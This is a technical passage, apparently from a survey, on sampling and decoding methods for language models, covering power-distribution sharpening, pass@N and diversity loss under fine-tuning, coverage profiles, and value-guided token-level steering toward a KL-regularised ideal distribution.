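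Forster and colleagues offer two explanations, which their data could not distinguish. The model may do well because there is only one right answer, or because inflection is simple enough to learn from the available examples. To support the second explanation, they cite a different type of model that they trained on only 56 examples of Zarma, a West African language. Its most probable output was empty for 81% of test words. Both explanations are probably right. The calculation by Yoshida and colleagues shows that having many right answers is enough to cause the problem, and the Zarma result shows that too little data can cause it even when there is only one.

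### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A mathematics problem also has one right answer, though many lines of reasoning lead to it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed to draw whole outputs from the power distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the model's own distribution, and as $\alpha$ grows it concentrates on the most probable output. Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$.

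Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 is different, because it sharpens each next-token distribution separately and so ignores what follows. In the earlier example, greedy decoding starts with A (0.6) and misses the most probable sequence, which starts with B (0.4). If A and B each have two possible continuations, low-temperature sampling starts with B 16% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution does so 51% of the time, because it depends on the probabilities of complete sequences.

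Nobody can compute the sum over all outputs, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and randomly keeps either the new version or the old one, with odds that favour the more probable text. It does this ten times before the model writes the next block. On competition mathematics, this method used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

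The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last row shows results for a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
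| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power distribution | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sampling from the power distribution performed almost as well as reinforcement learning, without training or checking the answers. But most of the gain over plain sampling came from the low temperature, which requires no extra computation.

Follow-up work has made the method faster and its benefits less certain. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel and regularly copies the most promising ones. It is 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler at similar accuracy. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that neither the original sampler nor *Power-SMC* gets close to the power distribution in realistic running times. Both mostly keep whatever is most probable. A much simpler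 procedure, which wrote 16 answers at low temperature and copied the four most probable every 64 tokens, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, against 70.6% for *Power-SMC*.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. This helped one instruction-tuned model, but the base model began to produce answers that were far too short. The bias that had produced empty translations remained. Earlier samplers had avoided it only because they were inaccurate, as was beam search.

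Karan and Du's sampler helped less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on three base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On MATH500, it improved accuracy by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, a more difficult mathematics competition, it gave no consistent gain, while reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 10% to 19%. The sampler also increased the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

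### When probable answers are right

Whether sharpening helps on a given question depends on a simple condition. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance that an answer drawn from the power distribution is correct, and let $\delta(\alpha)$ be the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the power distribution. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this gap to determine when sharpening is beneficial. A general formula in *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) then gives

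$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\,(1 - P(\alpha))\,\delta(\alpha)$$

Accuracy rises with $\alpha$ as long as correct answers are more probable on average than incorrect ones. This can reverse as $\alpha$ increases, and accuracy then falls. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 10%. Another line, with a probability of 15%, leads to one wrong answer, and the remaining 55% is spread evenly over 55 other wrong answers.

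| | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 30% | 52% | 37% |
| Most common wrong answer | 15% | 39% | 63% |

At first, sharpening removes the scattered errors. With further sharpening, the most probable wrong line of reasoning overtakes the three right ones combined, because the formula raises each line's probability to the power separately before adding them up.

At $\alpha = 4$ a single sample is still more likely to be right than at $\alpha = 1$, but a majority vote among many samples gives the wrong answer. Majority voting is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which two outputs count as similar if their final answers agree. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) observed this effect in practice when sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ lowered voting accuracy in seven of nine model-benchmark combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They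 also point out that the same $\alpha$ affects some questions far more than others, so no single setting suits them all.

The case for sharpening assumes that, among answers to the same question, the more probable ones tend to be correct. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, states this assumption explicitly. Zenn and Geiping tested it on six benchmarks. Across different questions, higher probability usually did correlate with correctness, so it helps identify which questions a model has got right. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, which may explain why some of sharpening's clearest successes have been on MATH500. The correlation was also stronger on questions that the model usually answered correctly.

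Probability is therefore a good guide to quality when a task has one right output and the model already tends to find it, as in inflection and the easier mathematics problems. It is a poor guide when many outputs are good, as in translation, or when the model keeps making the same mistake. Both problems can occur with equations. If a model spreads 60% of its probability evenly over ten ways of writing the right formula and puts 10% on the only way of writing a wrong one, the wrong formula is the most probable output. Checking that formula against the table would reveal the mistake.

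## Does next-token training prepare a model for repeated sampling?

If a computer can check outputs, as it can check a formula against its table, the right output doesn't have to be the most probable one. It only has to turn up once among the samples. The usual measure is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled outputs is correct. If each sample solves a problem with probability $p$, independently of the others, then for that problem

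$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p$ = 1%, this is 63% for 100 samples and almost 100% for 1,000.

A benchmark score averages this quantity over many problems. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that averaging $p$ first and then computing pass@N from the average gives too high a figure. Suppose $p$ is 0.2 on half of the problems and 0 on the rest. The average of 0.1 gives a pass@10 of 65%, but the true figure is 45%, because extra samples don't help on problems where $p$ is 0. Pass@N therefore depends on how $p$ varies across problems. Next-token training on large amounts of varied text tends to improve pass@N, but fine-tuning on a small set of examples can lower it even while pass@1 rises.

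### More fine-tuning, fewer problems solved

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a general language model, on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They used the ordinary token-level loss and trained the model to give the answer directly, without any reasoning. On 500 test problems, they got these results:

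| Passes through the training data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

This result comes from fine-tuning, in which the already pre-trained model went through the same 12,000 problems four times. The much larger Llama-3-70B behaved similarly, with pass@4K falling from 84.2% to 65.9%.

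Lucky guesses partly explain the high scores at the start. The clearest case is the 2024 AIME, where the smaller model's pass@4K fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 4,000 random guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time, but nobody could pick it out without knowing the answer. The experiment shows that the model's answers became less varied, but the drop in score is larger than the loss a user would experience.

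### Overconfidence

On a single problem, pass@N can't fall while pass@1 rises, because both increase with $p$, but this can happen when they are averaged over two problems. In an example from Chen, Raventós and colleagues, one model always solves the first problem and never solves the second, so its pass@N is 50% for every N. Another model has a 0.1 probability of solving each problem per sample. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@N exceeds the first model's at seven samples and reaches 99.5% at 50.

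The fine-tuned model became more like the first of these. The probability it gave to its greedy answer rose with each pass through the data, and only a small share of its most confident answers were right. When a model this confident is wrong, further samples mostly repeat the same mistake.

How confident a model should be depends on the number of samples. Chen, Raventós and colleagues derived upper and lower limits on the best probability for the top answer, and both fall as the number of samples grows. Suppose only two answers are plausible and the first is right 60% of the time. With one sample, the model should always give the first answer, and it will succeed 60% of the time. With two samples, it should give the first answer with probability 0.6, which raises the chance that at least one sample is right to 76%. With ten, the best probability is about 0.51 and that chance is 99.9%, compared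 with 60% for a model that always gives the first answer.

Easy problems contributed most to the overconfidence. Early in the first pass, training on problems of any difficulty improved the test loss for 256 samples, but near the end of that pass, training on the easiest problems made it worse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model fine-tuned to reason. The model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of fairly easy word problems, but 54% on harder geometry problems.

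A model inevitably loses some variety as it gets better at problems with one right answer. But *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tracked a model during fine-tuning on games and found that its moves lost more variety than the gain in accuracy required. Most of the loss came in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy had improved much.

### Training for many samples

If users will draw N samples, training can maximise the chance that at least one of them is right. Chen, Raventós and colleagues call this direct coverage optimisation. For a training example whose correct answer has probability $p$, the loss is

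$$\ell_N = -\log\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right)$$

With N = 1 this is the ordinary loss. For larger N, its gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N p (1-p)^{N-1}}{1 - (1-p)^N}$$

With N = 256, $F$ is 0.88 at $p$ = 0.001, 0.21 at $p$ = 0.01 and practically zero at $p$ = 0.05. Once 256 samples are likely to include the right answer, the example has almost no further effect on the model.

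Models trained this way did best when the N in the loss was close to the number of samples in the test. Those trained for many samples did worse when tested with only a few.

The problem and the benefit were both smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. With the ordinary loss, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then slipped to 60.9% after five. The new loss reached 64.3% after five passes, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary loss. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. Drawing 64 solutions per example took about ten times as much computation as the training step.

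Theorem proving is a more realistic test, because a proof checker can verify a proof without a reference proof. Chen, Raventós and colleagues applied their factor to each proof step separately. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, their best single model proved 56.5% of test theorems from the Lean proof assistant's mathematics library, against 55.6% for the model trained with the ordinary loss. Combining five models trained with different settings raised this to 62.2%, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary model given the same total number of attempts. The comparison didn't include a combination of five models trained with the ordinary loss, so most of that gain may come from combining different models.

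Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the method to other ways of using samples. They start from the probability $\tilde{p}$ that the whole procedure returns the right answer, and train on $-\log \tilde{p}$. The ordinary gradient is then multiplied by

$$w = \frac{p}{\tilde{p}} \cdot \frac{d\tilde{p}}{dp}$$

For pass@N, this gives $F$ again. For majority voting, success is approximated as at least $k$ correct answers out of N. If the right answer has a probability of 35% and its strongest rival 10%, a majority vote over many samples will almost always succeed, so there is little point in training further on that example. The approximation is rough because the number of correct answers needed to win depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

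They tested the method by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on MATH, after two ordinary passes through the data. When the model answered directly, training for 64 samples raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. The evidence for majority voting is weaker. With 64 votes, the best model scored 26.2% and the ordinary one 23.9%, each with a standard error of about two points. In reinforcement learning, the same idea raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%.

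Changing the training data can prepare a model for repeated sampling without a new loss. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (*Don't Repeat Yourself*, 2026) had Qwen3-4B write five solutions to each programming problem one at a time, showing it the earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then fine-tuned the model to produce each solution from the problem alone. They did not check whether the solutions were correct.

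| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@100 before | pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

Gains of 7 to 17 points remained on problems held out of training. Training on five independently written solutions changed pass@100 by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points, so the gains came from variety among the solutions. Raising the original model's sampling temperature brought HumanEval+ to 91.0% at best. Since Fithian and colleagues used the ordinary token-level loss throughout, that loss does not by itself make a model's outputs narrow. Training on one solution per problem does less to preserve the alternatives.

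### The coverage profile

The loss is an average, and an average can hide the few responses that a model almost never writes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that counts them. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response $y$, drawn from the source of the training data, is one that the model underrates by a factor of N or more:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \text{source}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

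Despite the name, a lower value is better. The factor N corresponds to a number of samples. If the source writes a certain good response 20% of the time and the model writes it 0.2% of the time, the model's probability is lower by a factor of 100. With 100 samples, the model has an 18% chance of writing that response at least once, which is close to the 20% chance from a single draw from the source.

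The profile therefore helps predict whether best-of-N will succeed. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that if $\text{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, best-of-N with at least $2M \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples from the model scores at most $\text{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below the source, for any score between 0 and 1. For example, if the model gives 5% of the source's responses a probability at least 100 times too low, 922 samples bring best-of-N within 6 percentage points of the source. The guarantee assumes that best-of-N selects by the true score rather than an imperfect substitute.

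A good profile is also necessary, in the sense that for every N there is some score on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$. That score rewards exactly the responses to which the model assigns too little probability. The shortfall can be smaller on real tasks. If only the final answer counts, for example, a model may miss the source's line of reasoning but still reach the correct answer by a different one.

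### Why a high loss can hide good coverage

The loss does give some information about coverage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which the model's expected loss on whole responses exceeds the lowest possible value, which the source itself would achieve. Chen, Huang and colleagues use the bound

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\log(N/e)}$$

This bound is of little use for long outputs, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. The bound then guarantees that the model underrates at most 10% of responses by a factor of N only if N is at least about $10^{44}$.

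The bound is so pessimistic because a few responses can dominate the KL divergence. Suppose a response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and there are 1,000 training examples. The response will most likely not appear in them, and a model that copies the observed frequencies will give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but $\text{Cov}_N$ is only 0.0001, because the response the model misses has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

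The main theorem shows that this is a general advantage of next-token training. Like the result of Foster and colleagues on imitation, it assumes that the model class contains the source. For a class of $|\Pi|$ models and $n$ training examples, it implies that the model with the lowest training loss satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and up to constant factors,

$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{\log |\Pi|}{n \log N} + \frac{\log |\Pi_N| + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

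Here $|\Pi_N|$ is roughly the number of models that remain distinct when we ignore probability differences smaller than a certain power of N. The output length does not appear, and the first term shrinks as the number of samples grows. The KL divergence has no such guarantee and can grow in proportion to length, even in a class with a single adjustable weight. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore say that coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy.

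The reason is that the logarithm penalises severe underrating. If a model gives a training response at most $1/N$ of the probability that the source gives it, the model's loss on that response is at least $\log N$ higher than the source's. A model that does this often could have the lowest training loss only by making up the difference on other examples, which is very unlikely with enough data.

The theorem describes the exact minimum of the loss, which real training only approaches. For autoregressive linear models, which use fixed features, the researchers proved that one pass of plain gradient descent over the data can produce a model whose coverage worsens as sequences get longer. Normalizing each update by the size of its gradient removes this problem. They suspect that Adam, the standard training algorithm, has a similar benefit because it also rescales its updates, but they have not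 proved it.

Another experiment tested the effect of path length by training small transformers to find paths through graphs that had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. About 5% of the graphs followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. By the end of training, the KL divergence had grown in proportion to path length, mostly because of these graphs. The coverage profile was about the same for all three lengths, because a failure counts once however long the path is.

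### When a lower loss costs coverage

In a second graph experiment, the loss and coverage moved in opposite directions. Each graph had four valid paths, one of which appeared in the training data. Chen, Huang and colleagues first pre-trained a transformer on an equal mixture of three classes of graph. They then fine-tuned it on two of these classes, which made up 90% and 10% of the examples and had opposite rules for choosing the path. A graph's class could be calculated from the graph itself, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn in fine-tuning.

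The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first, while the model was learning both rules about equally well, then worsened as the model came to favour the common one. To see why with a simplified calculation, suppose the model can't tell the classes apart and divides its probability between the two paths.

| | 50% on each path | 90% on the common path, 10% on the rare one |
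|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Responses underrated by a factor of 8 or more | 0% | 10% |
| pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

For a model that can't distinguish the classes, the 90/10 split has the lowest possible loss. It is also better for a single sample but worse for eight, and the difference disappears with 100. Repeated data can't explain the result, because the model saw new examples at every step of fine-tuning.

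This matters when developers choose between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. They usually choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. The coverage profile usually can't be calculated, because the source's probabilities are unknown, so Chen, Huang and colleagues compare checkpoints with each other in a tournament. For each checkpoint and each rival, they count the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. As with the ρ-estimator, the winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is the lowest. The tournament is practical when there are only a few checkpoints, and it doesn't assume that any of them matches the source. In the graph experiment, it chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence. When a program can check the outputs, developers can also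 measure pass@N directly.

### Long pre-training and repeated fine-tuning

These results are consistent when pre-training and fine-tuning are considered separately. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, pre-trained models with up to 17 billion weights on up to 350 billion tokens. On the HumanEval programming problems, the negative logarithm of pass@k fell as a power of the number of samples, k, and it fell more steeply for models pre-trained with more computation. More next-token training therefore improved single attempts and increased the benefit of further samples.

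Roberts and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between training and sampling. A model half the size can draw twice as many samples with the same computation. Using 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights, they found that repeated sampling favours smaller models trained on much more text than the usual 20 tokens per weight. They call this overtraining, meaning more text per weight rather than more passes through a small dataset. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, but the tasks were simple and all the models were small by current standards.

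In the MATH experiment, the model trained repeatedly on only 12,000 problems, each with one reference answer, until it became confident in answers that were often wrong. But the amount of training alone doesn't determine the outcome. Several passes helped when the model wrote out its reasoning, and the graph model lost coverage without any repetition. Later training can also reduce the coverage gained in pre-training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that common reinforcement learning methods raised pass@1 but left pass@256 below the base model's on several mathematics benchmarks. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats whether the base model's coverage survives such training as an open question.

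Equation models such as NeSymReS have an advantage here because they can be trained on a practically unlimited number of synthetic examples. But they could still lose coverage as the graph model did. If a model can't tell which of two kinds of equation fits a table, next-token training will favour the kind that is more common in the training data, and a search may need many more samples to find the other.

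## Which goals can be fed back during generation, and what would perfect feedback do?

Best-of-N uses a score only once, after the outputs are complete, but a score could also influence each token as the model writes. Both uses require a score that a computer can calculate without knowing the right answer, and many measures in research papers do not meet this requirement. For those that do, a short formula describes how perfect feedback would change the model's probabilities. Calculating this change exactly is usually impractical, and the methods that approximate it differ greatly in how much computation they need.

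### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a decision process. In each state, a program takes an action, which leads to a new state and may earn a reward. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, describe translation in this way, and the same description fits any model that writes token by token:

- The state is the input together with the tokens written so far.
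- The action is the next token.
- The new state is the old text with that token added, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The reward is zero until the model writes the end marker, and then it is the score of the finished output.

The main difficulty is that the reward comes only once the output is finished. If a 30-token equation fits badly, its score does not identify the wrong token. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that a score for the finished output does not determine how to divide the credit among the tokens, so any division needs further assumptions. The model's own probability is available after every token, so beam search can rank unfinished outputs by probability, but not by how well they will eventually fit.

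The score need not be differentiable, because a method that compares candidates needs only a number for each. For example, it can score a program by the number of tests it passes, even though that number changes in jumps. Some methods do use gradients. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the gradient of a learned judge to insert a few steering tokens, because methods that only sample depend on the base model to produce good candidates.

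### Scores that need the answer

Leblond and colleagues call a score privileged if calculating it requires the reference. BLEU is privileged because it compares a translation with a human one. Researchers can report it on a test set, but a user with a new sentence has no reference. An unprivileged score needs only the input and the output. The same distinction applies to other tasks:

| Task | Unprivileged | Privileged |
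|---|---|---|
| Equations | Fit to the given rows, size | Match with the true formula, fit on rows the user does not have |
| Programs | Public tests, compiler errors | Hidden tests |
| Translation | Learned judge that compares the output with the source | BLEU, METEOR |
| Mathematics problems | Learned judge, agreement among samples | Match with the known answer |
| Formal proofs | Verdict of a proof checker | Similarity to a reference proof |

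Two methods can make some use of a privileged score. Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the reference with the model's own samples, so it can use METEOR when no reference is available. A neural network can also learn to predict the score. But to predict BLEU accurately, the network would first have to work out the reference translation, which, as Leblond and colleagues observe, is the translation problem itself.

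An unprivileged score may be inaccurate. In most rows of the table, it is a proxy for a privileged goal, as public tests are for hidden ones. Leblond and colleagues built one that compares each translation with its source sentence, using a multilingual network's internal representations of the words. For English to German, human references scored 81.4 on average, and a model's greedy translations scored 83.0. The researchers suspect this is because the model's translations follow the source more closely.

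### The ideal distribution

Even an accurate score makes a poor target by itself. A method that maximised only the fit to the given rows would put all its probability on the best-fitting equations, however long or strange they were. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. According to *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this penalty reduces reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the score, and helps the model keep its existing abilities.

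Let $p$ be the base model's distribution over complete outputs for a given input, $q$ the distribution after steering, and $r(y)$ the score of output $y$. The objective is to maximise

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(q(y)/p(y))$ over outputs drawn from $q$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best choice is

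$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

To see why, solve this formula for the score, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log Z + \beta \log (q^*(y)/p(y))$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q = q^*$. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form, and *EXACT* (2026) derives the same distribution with a Lagrange multiplier.

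For example, suppose the base model writes an equation with an R² of 1 in 1% of its samples, and all its other equations have an R² of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal distribution gives the better equation a probability of 1.6%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 60%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it gives 99.6%. But even perfect feedback cannot produce an equation that has zero probability under the base model, however small $\beta$ is.

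When outputs can only succeed or fail, *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) gives success a score of 0 and failure a score of −1. The formula for the ideal then multiplies the probability of each successful output by 1 and that of each failure by $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 0.00005 when $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the successes remain, in the same proportions as before, which gives the base model's distribution conditional on success.

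### The same ideal, one token at a time

A model that writes from left to right needs a rule for the next token. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use a value function, which rates a partial output by what it may lead to:

$$V(y_1, \dots, y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\right]$$

This is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the base model might complete the partial output. Under the ideal distribution, the outputs that begin with $y_1, \dots, y_t$ have a total probability of $p(y_1, \dots, y_t)\,V(y_1, \dots, y_t)/Z$. Dividing this by the corresponding total for the first $t-1$ tokens gives the rule:

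$$q^*(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \, \frac{V(y_1, \dots, y_t)}{V(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

A sampler that applies this rule at every token draws exactly from $q^*$, without changing the model's weights.

If the goal is simply success, $V$ can be the chance that the base model will succeed from that point, and the rule becomes Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used this version to steer text towards attributes such as formality. Suppose the next token is either A or B:

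| Token | Base probability | Chance of success afterwards | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The two products sum to 0.20, so the base model succeeds 20% of the time. Dividing each product by 0.20 gives the last column. B is now the more likely token, even though the base model gives A four times the probability of B.

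If the sampler uses the new probabilities for this token only and the base model generates the rest, the success rate rises to 40%. Always choosing B would raise it to 60%, but the rule still gives A a probability of 0.4 because it reproduces the base model's successful outputs in their original proportions, and 40% of those begin with A. If the sampler also applies the rule to every later token, it always succeeds, because any token that makes success impossible has a value of zero and the sampler never chooses it.

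### Why the score so far is a poor guide

An unfinished equation often can't be scored directly. In the first section's example, the correct formula was $x_1^2 + x_1 x_2$. After `add mul x1 x1`, the operator `add` still lacks its second argument, so the equation has no value. Filling the gap with 0 gives $x_1^2$, whose R² on the four data points is −0.43. That is worse than a constant formula, even though the right continuation would fit perfectly.

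A learned judge can score any text, finished or not. However, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a judge trained only to compare finished outputs may give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. In an extreme case, it scores every partial output zero and every complete output correctly. Such a judge fits its training data perfectly, but steering by it changes nothing until the last token. Yang and Klein's method also needs a judge suited to unfinished text. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) explains that the method's predictor must estimate whether the text will eventually have the attribute, so an ordinary classifier is unsuitable.

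A more reasonable choice is the average final score over the base model's completions. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, multiply each token's probability by the exponential of this average divided by $\beta$. They prove this is optimal for an objective that assumes the sampler steers only the current token and the base model writes the rest. But the sampler will steer the later tokens too, so the average is too low for a token that can lead to a rare but excellent continuation.

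Zhou and colleagues show the difference with two branches. The left branch always ends with a score of 0.1. On the right, the base model scores 1 in 5% of its completions and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.05. A rule based on averages prefers the left branch at every $\beta$, if the base model considers the branches equally likely. The exact value function leads to a different choice once $\beta$ is small. To compare the branches on the scale of the original scores, take $\beta \log V$:

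| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right branch | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

With a small $\beta$, the penalty is low enough for the sampler to steer towards the 5% of completions that score 1, which makes the right branch better. The two methods differ in their value functions, not in how they penalise moving away from the base model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the penalties for single tokens add up to the penalty on whole outputs if later tokens count as much as earlier ones. Zhang shows that token-level rules built from $\beta \log V$ combine into the ideal distribution over whole outputs, whereas rules built from average scores do not in general.

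In practice, averages can work almost as well. Zhou and colleagues guided Llama 3 8B with a small network that predicted either the average or the value used in their own method. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 77.8% with averages and to 78.4% with their method, which also stayed much closer to the base model (a KL divergence of 2.65 instead of 6.39). On the harder MATH problems, averages lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.4% to 24.9%, while their method raised it to 27.1%.

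*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead rates a partial output by its best possible completion, the opposite extreme from the average. $\beta \log V$ approaches the best-completion rating as $\beta$ falls towards zero, and the average as $\beta$ grows. For equations, rating by best fit alone would be almost useless, because nearly every beginning has a perfect completion. After `add sin x1`, for instance, the model could write the correct formula minus $\sin x_1$. A penalty on size lowers the rating of a token whose effect must be cancelled later in this way.

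### What exactness would cost

The value function averages over all possible completions. With 20 tokens left and ten options for each, there are $10^{20}$ completions. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues say computing the exact value is typically intractable. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes token-level guidance as a heuristic, even when the formula for whole outputs is exact.

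Rejection sampling doesn't need the value function. It draws complete outputs from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The accepted outputs follow the ideal distribution exactly, but getting one may take many draws. Suppose success requires the right choice at each of 20 tokens, and the base model makes each choice correctly half the time. Rejection sampling then needs about a million complete outputs for one success. With the exact value function, a sampler can reject each wrong token immediately, so it needs about two tries per token, or 40 in total. Good feedback on partial outputs can therefore make rare successes practical to find, provided that the base model gives each necessary token a reasonable probability.

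An approximate value function may lose some of this advantage as its errors accumulate. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues give an example in which the model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and the goal is to avoid c. The ideal sampler writes a and b equally often. If the value function is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the sampler writes a 52.4% of the time. This bias is hard to distinguish from chance over 100 letters, but over 10,000 it produces about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. Every output still avoids c, so the error here distorts only the variety of the outputs. For a broad class of errors, the researchers prove that a sampler can prevent this accumulation by occasionally deleting tokens it has already written.

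### Where a score can enter

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes methods that revise an answer step by step from those that generate several candidates and select one. To compare how much computation methods need, it is more useful to group them by how they obtain and use the score. A method can choose among finished outputs, complete partial outputs to score them, predict the score of a partial output, or add the score to the prompt and request a revision.

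In the table, each token the base model generates counts as one model call. $T$ is the output length, and the examples are for a 30-token equation.

| Use of the score | Model calls | Score calculations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among $N$ finished outputs | $NT$ | $N$ | $N = 32$: 960 calls, 32 scores |
| Complete the output once for each of $k$ candidate tokens | about $kT^2/2$ | $kT$ | $k = 3$: 1,335 calls, 90 scores |
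| Predict the score for each of $k$ candidate tokens | $T$, plus up to $kT$ predictor calls | none | $k = 3$: 30 calls, 90 predictor calls |
| Write the score into the prompt, $R$ times | $(R+1)T$ | $R$ | $R = 3$: 120 calls, 3 scores |

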